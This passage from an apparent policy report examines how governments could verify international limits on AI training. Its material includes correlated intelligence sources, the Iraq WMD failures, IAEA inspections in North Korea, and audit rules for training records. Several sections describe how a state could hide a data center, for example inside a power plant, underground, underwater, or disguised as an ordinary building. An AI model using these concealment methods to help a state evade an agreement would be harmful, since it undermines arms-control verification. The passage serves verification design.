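| All three are independent | 8 × 4 × 15 = 480 | 96% |
| The power figure repeats what the images showed | 8 × 15 = 120 | 86% |
| The human report also derives from the images | 8 | 30% |

The analysts have the same three reports in every row, so "three sources agree" would be an accurate summary each time. But in one row they can be nearly certain, and in another they are probably looking at an ordinary building.

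Both kinds of repetition could easily happen. Without a utility's records, an analyst has to estimate power from the satellite picture. An informant may have read a published analysis of that picture, or guessed an interviewer's beliefs from the questions. Partial overlap is more common than outright copying, and would give a probability between those in the table.

### Independence between AI sources

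Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and power monitoring as independent channels, so a building that looks ordinary from above may still show an unusual power draw. They are right about some errors, since a false roof that hides the chillers does not change the electricity meter's reading.

But the two channels also measure much the same thing, since cooling equipment removes the heat that the electricity produces. A bitcoin mine has both the fans and the flat power demand of an AI data center. An analyst who mistakes the mine for an AI data center in the pictures will probably make the same mistake with the power records. The channels therefore provide fairly independent evidence that a building uses a lot of electricity, but their evidence that the electricity is used for AI is hardly independent.

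Public sources also overlap. The Federation of American Scientists study describes satellite imagery as an independent layer of information that can lend credibility to existing lists of data centers, which vary in accuracy. An image can confirm that a listed building exists and is about the right size, but not who owns it or what chips it contains. Analysts often take those details from the same company statements as the list. Much public research also draws on data from one institute, Epoch AI. A government that cited both Epoch AI's map and Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates of untraced chips would be relying largely on one set of data.

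Collecting more kinds of data doesn't necessarily help. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, proposes linking building permits, electricity use, job advertisements, satellite data and water consumption in one system to reveal hidden construction or training. Many of these signals have the same cause, large-scale construction. A new chemical plant would also need permits, a grid connection, cleared land and water. Only the job advertisements would clearly distinguish a data center from the plant, and a secret project wouldn't publish any. Most of the databases the post names cover the United States, where outsiders already know the most.

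### Agreement about the wrong question

Independent sources can agree and still not corroborate the claim that matters. Images, power records and a supplier's invoice might all show that a building holds a 30 MW data center. Together they establish a violation if the state never declared the data center, but if it did, they only confirm that the data center exists and don't show whether the chips trained a model above the limit.

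A government without access to a data center can learn about its workload only through human sources and cyber intrusion. An engineer's account of a forbidden run would be much more credible if stolen logs matched it. Without such logs, analysts may settle for checking the details they can, such as the layout of the building or the name of the manager. Getting these right shows that the engineer has worked there, but it gives little reason to believe the rest of the account, because an engineer who was lying about the run would know them too.

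### One disguise against several sources

Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others cover. They also list a way to evade each method that a state can use without the target's consent:

| Method | How a violator might evade it |
|---|---|
| Energy monitoring | Mask the consumption, or put the data center in a power plant |
| Remote sensing | Build underground, or pump the heat into a large body of water |
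| Customs data | Make chips at home, or use older ones |
| Financial intelligence | Buy through shell companies |
| Whistleblowers | Secrecy and a small organization |

A violator who had to defeat each method separately would have a hard job, but some tricks work against several methods at once. A data center inside a power plant can take its electricity before it reaches the grid, so the grid's records may show nothing odd. Many power plants also have large cooling towers, waste heat, fences and guards, so the same location weakens the evidence from ordinary and thermal images too.

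Even a large site may be able to generate its own power secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 MW and notes that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own generators could make off-grid power look normal.

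A state also controls access to several sources at once. It can order a utility to withhold or falsify its records, close its airspace to foreign aircraft and stop key staff from traveling. It has much less control over a foreign satellite or a foreign chip maker's sales records. Counting the disciplines therefore overstates the protection they offer, because a single decision by the inspected state can compromise three sources that all depend on its honesty.

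### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their joint judgment for policymakers, on Iraq's weapons programs. The agencies said that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons, and most believed that it was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, investigators searched the country and found that all of this was wrong. A presidential commission then reviewed the evidence behind the estimate. *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, shows how a handful of weak sources came to look like broad agreement.

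The biological judgment depended on Curveball, an Iraqi who had appeared at a German refugee center in 1999, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which led the search after the invasion, recounts his claim that Iraq had built seven mobile plants for making biological agents and had started production in three of them. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and refused to give the Americans direct access. The U.S. Defense Department's human intelligence service passed on almost 100 of his reports without trying to establish whether he was truthful.

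Three other people seemed to confirm the story.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA withdrew it as fabricated in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | The source took it back in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The Defense Department warned in May 2002 that the source was a fabricator, but didn't recall the report |
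| A fourth source | 1 | The commission judged it problematic, and published few details |

About 97 percent of the reports came from one man, Curveball. The estimate attributed the claim to multiple sources, which was literally true. Even a CIA division chief who had heard that Curveball might be a fabricator thought little of it at first, because he assumed other reporting supported the same conclusion.

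Analysts did check Curveball's account. Contractors confirmed that the kind of equipment he described would work, and other intelligence confirmed that some of the buildings existed. One CIA officer objected that this showed only that Curveball had been to the places, and that he could have found some of the rest in published material. In terms of the earlier example, those checks had a likelihood ratio not much above 1.

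A satellite image offered a much better test. Curveball had described the route by which trailers entered and left one site, and the image showed a wall across it. Analysts set the image aside and suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. When images didn't show equipment that another source had described, analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding it. An image can't corroborate a story if analysts would accept the story whatever the image showed.

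The chemical judgment relied mainly on pictures of tanker trucks at about 11 sites, many of them ammunition depots. Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, and from March 2002 analysts saw more of them. But the United States also began photographing many more sites that month, and its imagery collection on Iraqi weapons more than doubled between 2001 and 2002. The trucks may have been going to the depots all along, perhaps to supply water or fight fires.

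Public data on AI could mislead in the same way. The share of the world's AI computing power covered by Epoch AI's map roughly tripled in about a year, partly because the researchers kept searching. Anyone counting one country's new entries could mistake a better search for a sudden building program.

Analysts inferred chemical weapons from the trucks, then weapons already issued to the army, then recent production. The commission calls this "layering", because analysts based each judgment on the one before without carrying over its uncertainty. Analysts assessing a suspected data center could do the same, inferring a data center from cooling equipment, then AI chips, then a particular model of chip, then a run above the limit. If each of those four steps were 80 percent likely given the one before, an invented but generous figure, the last would be only 41 percent likely.

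Errors also spread from one program to another. The chemical weapons analysts had been moving toward the view that Iraq didn't have much of a program, until Curveball's reports on biological weapons persuaded them otherwise. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* points out that he claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons. A reader who saw confident findings on both programs could easily have taken each as support for the other.

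The technical disciplines produced a lot of material but little evidence. The agencies originally cited more than two dozen intercepts as signs of a renewed chemical program, but a later review found usable information in only a handful. MASINT sources produced over 1,000 reports on Iraqi weapons between June 2000 and January 2003, but none gave a definite indication of weapons activity.

British intelligence made similar mistakes. The *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by Lord Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors, reports in the conclusions reprinted by Fox News' *Raw Data* that checks after the war cast doubt on a high proportion of the human sources behind the British assessments. One of the main sources had reported with authority on some subjects, but on others had passed on what he had heard within his circle. Hearsay is a particular danger to corroboration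 because two honest informants in the same circle may repeat the same rumor. AI researchers also gossip about rival laboratories, and a false rumor about a secret cluster could reach an intelligence service through several of them.

The American agencies had no system that recorded which sources a finished assessment relied on, so nobody could easily trace the effects of a bad source. An AI verification agency would need such a record from the start. For each suspected site, the record should show which images analysts used, what they assumed about the chips, and who had told them where to look.

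### When the sources did converge

Separate sources corroborated one another about Iraq's earlier nuclear program. In November 1990, American analysts thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War, defectors and other sources revealed a program far larger than any intelligence service had estimated, with several methods of enriching uranium. A defector described electromagnetic enrichment machines. In June 1991, international inspectors photographed trucks carrying such machines away from a site, and in September they seized documents on weapon design.

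Each of these sources could have been wrong for a different reason. The defector might have lied to win asylum, the inspectors might have misidentified the machinery on the trucks, and someone might have forged the papers. It is hard to think of a single mistake or deception that would explain all three. Having lost the war, Iraq also had to admit inspectors it couldn't fully control.

A second success concerned biological weapons. In early 1995, UN inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria in 1988 than its civilian industry could use. In August, Hussein Kamil, who had run Iraq's weapons programs, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had produced large quantities of biological agents before the Gulf War. Import evidence and insider testimony complement each other because a government can threaten its own officials but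 can't easily alter a foreign supplier's records. For AI, a chip maker's sales records and an engineer's testimony would work similarly, unless the chips were made in the country under inspection.

Before 1991, the sources agreed on the wrong answer about Iraq's nuclear program. Satellites, agents and regular inspections of declared sites had all failed to reveal the program, and analysts took the lack of evidence for a coordinated effort as a sign that Iraq was years from a weapon. According to the commission, the shock of discovering the program helps to explain the opposite error in 2002, when analysts took the lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding.

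### When every source finds nothing

A government verifying an AI agreement would usually be in the position of those analysts in 1990, with several sources and no sign of a violation. The lack of any sign should reassure it less if its sources tend to miss the same sites.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that images reveal 50 percent of hidden sites on average, power records 35 percent and human sources 20 percent. If they miss sites independently, all three miss 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.8, or 26 percent, of the sites. But some sites are better hidden than others, so the table divides them into two equal groups while keeping the same average detection rates.

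| | Images detect | Power records detect | Human sources detect | Escape all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-hidden half | 20% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Other half | 80% | 60% | 30% | 6% |
| All sites | 50% | 35% | 20% | 35% |

Overall, 35 percent of sites escape detection, rather than the 26 percent that independence would imply, and more than nine-tenths of those that escape are well hidden. Extra sources also help less than they would if they were independent. If the government added three more with the same strengths and weaknesses, 21 percent of sites would still escape, rather than 7 percent.

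The average is also the wrong figure to use against a determined violator, who would try to be in the well-hidden half. If a government put the chance that a rival had such a site at 5 percent, and then found nothing with all three sources, its estimate would fall only to about 3 percent.

Epoch AI's experience suggests that separate sources tend to miss the same sites. According to 404 Media, Epoch AI acknowledges that some data centers are so obscure that no news, rumors or existing databases mention them. All three sources miss these sites for the same reason, which is that nobody has heard of them. Epoch AI also notes that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of AI computing.

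Silence from people is especially weak evidence that no secret AI project exists. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews can add confidence that there is none. But silence adds confidence only to the extent that someone would have talked if there were a project. If the chance of someone talking were 20 percent, silence by itself would lower the estimated probability of a secret project from 5 percent to 4 percent.

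### The cost of false leads

A government could try to miss fewer sites by following up weaker signals, but this would produce more false alarms. If a detection method wrongly flagged 1 percent of the estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centers that draw at least 0.1 MW, it would produce 100 to 300 false leads. Even if there were one real violation and the method caught it, each lead would have at most a 1 percent chance of being the real one.

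If a second, independent source also wrongly flagged 1 percent of innocent sites, it would cut the list to between one and three sites. But if both sources mistake bitcoin mines for AI data centers, the mines will stay on the list no matter how often analysts repeat the two checks.

Agreement between sources also proves less when analysts are searching many buildings. In the first example, a combined likelihood ratio of 480 raised a 5 percent suspicion to near certainty. If one building in 10,000 to 30,000 is in violation, the same evidence about a building picked at random gives only a 2 to 5 percent probability that it is the violator. The 5 percent starting point therefore assumes that analysts already had a reason to suspect that building. If their reason was the satellite image, they can't count the image again as evidence.

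### Whether hiding creates new evidence

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten judged that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out with full confidence if a state actively conceals them. A site at the upper end of that range could exceed even the loosest proposed limit within a year. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a combination of independent methods to work better than any single one, but they acknowledge that nobody has studied active concealment thoroughly and that public information doesn't show what intelligence agencies could achieve using all their resources.

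An optimistic reply is that a project hiding from one source often exposes itself to another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* gives an example. To avoid leaving a warm patch on the surface, a violator would put the data center's capsules deep, spread them out and choose water with a strong current. That rules out the sheltered coves where secret construction might otherwise seem easiest, and it makes more work for the installation and repair ships, which satellites can follow. Closing the area to fishing boats or setting up acoustic decoys would give foreign analysts another reason to look there. The study concludes that no single method would catch such a site, but that several together would make hiding much harder.

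The reply is persuasive for a data center on the seabed, where almost everything about the project is unusual, but weaker for one on land. According to the same study, a data center disguised as an ordinary industrial building is much easier to hide, because equipment can arrive in normal shipments and nobody would notice the staff coming and going. The disguise requires no unusual behavior, and it works because the site resembles thousands of others in whichever source an analyst uses.

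Suspicious behavior can also have an innocent explanation. Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors for years after destroying its stockpiles, partly because full cooperation would have revealed its weakness to Iran. Analysts found it hard to believe that a government behaving this way had nothing to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that states could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a government might close off a data center to protect model weights from thieves, or because it does lawful military work there. Secrecy is a good reason to investigate a site, but analysts would repeat their 2002 mistake about Iraq if they also counted it as confirmation of what they already suspect.

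## From secret intelligence to a finding other governments accept

An intelligence service can persuade its own government with a report that nobody else sees. If that government wants an international body to act, it has to show other governments some evidence, and it can lose the source by doing so. A very sharp photograph reveals how much detail the satellite can capture. A quotation from a private meeting narrows the list of possible informants to the people who were there.

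Governments often respond by sharing less. According to *Intel Inside* (Hibbs 2012), a country might degrade its photographs of a suspected site elsewhere before giving them to the IAEA, the nuclear safeguards agency, making them harder to authenticate. The former IAEA official Tariq Rauf says in an interview in *IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure* (Gevorgyan 2026) that the supplier often insists on anonymity. Other governments then can't examine the originals or consider the supplier's motives.

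A government can avoid revealing secret intelligence by finding public evidence of the same thing. Ulrich and colleagues note that governments can share analysis more easily, even with adversaries, if it contains no classified data. A government that learned of a large data center from a human source could buy a commercial satellite image of it and publish that instead. Governments can also give the intelligence to inspectors as a tip about where to look, and the inspectors then gather their own evidence. The IAEA came close to this in North Korea.

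### North Korea's waste sites

Hans Blix, then director general of the IAEA, described the case to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 1993). In May 1992 North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, a bomb material, and said it had separated it from reactor fuel in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the radioactive waste that separation leaves. Blix compared the two to gloves that don't match, because the waste implied plutonium that North Korea had not declared and the plutonium implied waste that it had not shown.

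Satellite images suggested where the missing waste might be. Blix attributed information about the sites only to "a third party", but an IAEA account on a UN website names the United States as the source of the images. Two IAEA officials had visited one of the buildings in September 1992 and seen a single storey containing military equipment. Pictures taken during its construction showed a lower storey that landscaping had since hidden. Pictures of a second location showed a waste site disappearing under earth, trees and shrubs. The officials had also visited another suspect site and dropped it once they were convinced it was not nuclear.

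North Korea said both remaining sites were military and refused access. On February 9, 1993, the agency demanded a special inspection, the first time it had done so for an undeclared site. Later that month, in a closed session, its staff showed the pictures and sample results to the Board of Governors, a group of member states that makes the agency's main decisions. The Board called for access without taking a vote. An inspector recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the images of the site before and after its burial were enough to win the Board's approval. North Korea still refused, and on April 1 the Board found it in non-compliance.

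The Board based its finding on North Korea's refusal to cooperate, which left the agency unable to verify the country's declaration. Nobody had to prove that the buildings held waste. Other governments only needed to believe that the pictures and samples together justified a visit.

An AI agreement could work the same way if it gave inspectors the right to visit undeclared sites. A satellite image of a suspected data center would justify a request to visit, and a refusal would break the agreement. But in the 51 days between the IAEA's formal demand and the Board's finding, 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP and most of another. The IAEA could wait because, as Blix explained, separating a kilogram of plutonium leaves about 200 cubic meters of waste, while a finished training run leaves no comparable trace.

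A tip about the workload is also harder to use without exposing its source. Suppose an agent reports a forbidden run in a declared data center. Inspectors could ask for records from the week of the run, but the operator might infer from their choice of week that someone had talked. Hiding the request among routine ones would be safer. If inspectors already examined 50 randomly chosen weeks of records every month, one more would hardly stand out.

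### How the agency checks a tip

The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) explains how the agency handles information about a state that comes from another state, an organization or an individual. This third-party information is a very small part of what the agency receives, while states' own nuclear accounts contain about 700,000 entries a year.

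Staff with relevant technical knowledge assess whether the information is accurate and its source credible. A group responsible for the country compares it with the state's declarations, inspection results and open sources. The agency had contracts with about 20 commercial imagery suppliers in 2014, so it could look for its own pictures of a site. If questions remain, the agency always approaches the state concerned first. It may then ask for an explanation by letter or send inspectors. Several layers of reviewers check the group's conclusions before the director general reports them to the Board.

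The agency acknowledges that some third-party information has lacked credibility. Hibbs recounts that in 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, concluded that intelligence about a revived Iraqi nuclear program was not genuine. The search after the invasion showed he was right. An international body can therefore judge intelligence better than the governments that supply it, although ElBaradei's conclusion did not prevent the war.

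### Why some states object

At a 2014 IAEA symposium, Russia's delegate, Grigory Berdennikov, accepted that the agency may use all relevant information available to it, but warned that governments invent allegations to put pressure on one another (*Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov*, 2014). He also feared that intelligence services would use inspectors to check their own reports, in effect turning the agency's safeguards department into a branch of those services. He wanted the agency to disclose the origin of any information it had not gathered through its own inspections, and to defend its credibility in open discussion at the Board.

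Iran has gone further, arguing that papers based on what it called fabricated intelligence neither entitled the agency to request access nor obliged Iran to consider the request, according to an article in Russia in Global Affairs. The article also contends that the Board based almost all of its non-compliance decisions on third-party information. That is only partly true of North Korea, where the agency already had questions from its own samples before it took much interest in the outside information.

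The objections are partly self-interested. Hibbs suggests that Russia feared bad information would give the United States a pretext to interfere in countries where Russia had allies. But the objections also have some basis. In 2012 officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear program leaked a document to the Associated Press to support their case, and the public could not judge whether it was authentic.

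Full disclosure would protect the accused but would probably end most intelligence sharing, since suppliers want anonymity. A better rule for AI would let secret information start an inquiry but not be the sole basis for a finding. Rauf describes a similar position at the IAEA, where intelligence may justify questions but the agency needs additional evidence before it takes further action. LobeLog's *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices* includes a call for the Board to set rules on how states provide such information and how the agency handles it. An AI agreement could set similar rules at the start.

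Under such a rule, a false tip could still cause an unnecessary inspection. A rival might send many false tips to disrupt a competitor's data centers or learn about them. An agreement could limit how many inspections each state may trigger in a year, but this would also restrict honest governments.

### A pledge not to interfere

Governments can also agree not to interfere with some of each other's intelligence sources. The 1972 agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, including the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, banned interference with national technical means and deliberate concealment from them. Neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a roof over a missile factory was not a violation. Later agreements, including New START, contained similar pledges.

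The pledge made satellite images more useful as evidence, because neither side could treat taking them as an offense. After Russia suspended New START inspections in 2023, the United States had to rely much more on such means. According to *After New START* (2026), American officials nevertheless reported that Russia remained below the limits until the treaty expired.

The table considers what a similar pledge could protect in an AI agreement.

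| Source of evidence | Possible promise | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and heat readings | No jamming, blinding or deliberate concealment | Good, with a long precedent |
| Permits, company filings and trade data | No new secrecy for records of data centers and chips | Fair, but states would want security exemptions |
| Chips and released models | Samples for testing on request | Fair for products already on sale |
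| Intercepted messages | No jamming of receivers outside the country | Of little use, since companies need encryption |
| Employees | Confidential reporting and no retaliation | Fair on paper, but hard to enforce |
| Recruited agents and cyber intrusion | Immunity from arrest or countermeasures | Very poor |

A government would give up little by promising not to interfere with satellites, but none is likely to promise that it won't arrest spies or remove intruders from its networks. The pledge would therefore mostly protect evidence about where the chips are and how much power they use, rather than about what they are running.

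The parties would also have to define concealment. A government could reasonably insist on ordinary roofs and fences, but moving a data center underground or disguising its cooling equipment might count as a violation. Some designs not intended to hide anything, such as Amazon's buildings without obvious outside fans, would be hard to classify. An exemption for existing practices would allow them, but those sites would remain hard to measure.

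The pledges also tend to end with the treaties that contain them. New START expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that President Trump declined a Russian proposal for both sides to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* warns that if something now blinded an early-warning satellite, analysts might suspect an attack. Governments could reduce this danger by protecting satellites in a separate agreement that would stay in force if any limit on AI collapsed.

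### The proposal from the Institute for Progress

In August 2026 IFP set out what American intelligence agencies should do about foreign AI. It proposed a joint organization for Chinese technology in which specialists in human sources, signals and counterintelligence would share leadership, offices and computer systems. Their targets would include AI laboratories' networks, the companies that service them, and semiconductor firms. Analysts from several agencies would have access to all the raw human and signals reports on these targets so they could warn of imminent risks, chip smuggling and broken commitments.

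Shared access should make it easier to notice that two reports come from the same source, which American analysts failed to do with Iraq. But more people could then expose an agent, so using a source conflicts with protecting it even within one government.

IFP separately recommends that the agencies monitor compute unilaterally. They would find out where foreign competitors have large numbers of chips and how they use them, without relying on those competitors' cooperation. IFP suggests using signals and human intelligence, satellite and infrared images, and supply-chain accounting. It compares this monitoring with the way American agencies track nuclear material and support the IAEA's investigations.

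The argument for doing this now is that governments might want an agreement before better verification tools are ready. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. Until they succeed, governments would probably have to rely on intelligence agencies for much of their assurance that other parties were complying.

IFP wants the White House to direct the work on Chinese AI through a classified memorandum, so the public might not find out if the White House issues one. A request for more funding or staff might be the first visible sign.

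The plan would mix verification with competition. The same organization would help enforce export controls meant to keep China behind, so Beijing would have good reason to see its monitoring as hostile. IFP also wants American agencies to mislead foreign services that try to steal AI technology. False files planted for thieves could also deceive a foreign service that was checking compliance, and might make a lawful American project look like a violation.

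### Who can rely on whom

Few states could run a program like this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that weaker states could rely on stronger ones. A country that trusted neither the United States nor China could still expect each to watch the other closely, since each would want to catch the other cheating.

This is a good reason to expect them to look for violations, but a weaker reason to believe their accusations. A rival has an incentive to exaggerate. It might also keep quiet about a real violation to protect an agent or to win a concession in another dispute. The United States and China could tolerate each other's violations while holding smaller countries to the rules. Each may also watch its own allies less closely than it watches its rival.

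Commercial satellite images would give smaller states some independence, at least for large sites. An international agency could give them more independence, but it would lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities. Baker and colleagues doubt that states would let such an agency spy, because that would expose those states to new risks. As one compromise, they suggest a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. These employees could confirm what a witness said, but the office would still choose the witnesses.

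### Theft and targeting

An intruder who checks compliance can also steal a model. IFP judges that well-resourced state hackers can already steal model weights from AI companies.

States could reduce this risk by limiting secret collection to location and capacity, and checking the workload with instruments that both sides have examined. A satellite image can't contain a model's weights. But the limit would cover only the spying that governments agreed to tolerate, and their spies would probably keep seeking the rest. A third-party verifier might reassure the inspected state that inspectors were not there to steal, though it would take longer to set up.

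Information about location carries a different danger, because a government that knows where its rival's chips are also knows what to attack. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a deterrence proposal on the threat of such attacks in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state aggressively pursuing dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage the effort, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The proposal assumes that each side can detect a threatening project and find the computers running it.

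Deterrence and verification therefore need much of the same intelligence. The proposal gives rivals a reason to monitor each other even without a treaty, but it also gives each a reason to hide or bury its data centers. Inspections could add to each side's fear. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV (2025) reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had warned that information from IAEA inspections of Iranian nuclear sites could leak.

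This objection is not very strong for the largest data centers. Epoch AI's public map already shows many of them, and a government planning an attack could find them without an agreement. For smaller or hidden sites, a declaration might create a new target list. A promise not to attack declared sites could help. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992 under an agreement not to attack them. Such a promise offers little protection in a major war, but in peacetime it would make declaring a site safer than hiding it.

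### When the evidence is ambiguous

A threat of sabotage makes false alarms especially dangerous, and innocent faults in AI computing can look like cheating. When a repeated computation gives a different answer, rounding is only one of several innocent explanations, some of which Baker and colleagues list:

| Innocent cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | The software deliberately draws random numbers | Record the starting values and reuse them |
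| Routing between parts of a model | A busy part sends a question elsewhere, so the answer depends on other users' questions | Repeat the whole batch of questions |
| Different rounding | Chips perform additions in a different order | Use whole-number arithmetic or fix the order |
| Memory error | A defect or cosmic ray changes a value | Repeat the computation and check the hardware |

Memory errors are rare. Baker and colleagues cite two studies, one that found up to about one error per billion hours of a device's operation and another that found up to about 30. At the higher rate, 100,000 chips running for a month would have about two errors. Repeating the computation would expose an error in the inspectors' own test. But if the error occurred in the original run, the record would fail the test every time, just as a forged one would.

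Inspectors therefore need a rule for how many failures justify an accusation. Suppose innocent faults spoil one in 10,000 segments of a training record, and a cheat has forged 1 percent of the segments. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation treats failures as independent.

| Rule | Chance of accusing an honest operator | Chance of catching the cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse after one failure in 300 checks | 3% | 95% |
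| Accuse after two failures in 300 checks | 0.04% | 80% |
| After a failure, make 300 new checks and accuse if any fail | 0.09% | 90% |

With 1,000 audits of honest operators a year, the simplest rule would produce about 30 false accusations. A second set of checks would reduce that to about one and still catch most cheats. It would not help if a software bug spoiled many segments at once. Inspectors would have to find the bug by examining the code with the operator.

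The second set of checks is an example of what Baker and colleagues call a focused investigation. They would begin one with a request for clarification, preferably made through a permanent commission of experts. Arms control offers precedents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says parties to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty must try to resolve concerns through consultation and clarification, while an on-site inspection is meant to establish whether a test took place. If a focused investigation of an AI project also failed to settle the matter, inspectors could ask for more detailed test results or, as a further step, to examine the code themselves. The operator would give up some secrecy at each stage.

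These steps take time. The United States and the Soviet Union had a permanent commission under the ABM Treaty, but about six years passed between the detection of the Krasnoyarsk radar and the Soviet admission. The radar stayed in place throughout, whereas a suspected training run could finish while experts were still discussing the first discrepancy.

In extreme cases, Baker and colleagues would let inspectors demand that the operator turn off some or all of its AI chips during an investigation. Pausing a single suspect cluster would be affordable. At a rental price of $2 per H100 per hour, turning off 10,000 chips would cost about $480,000 a day, not counting the disruption to users.

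Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties for repeated small violations that are never clearly proven. Without such penalties, a state could keep breaking the rules in small ways and blame a technical fault each time. But penalties without proof would also punish some honest operators, and a rival could try to trigger a penalty with false allegations. An agreement could discourage false allegations by requiring the accuser to pay for any pause that turned out to be unjustified.
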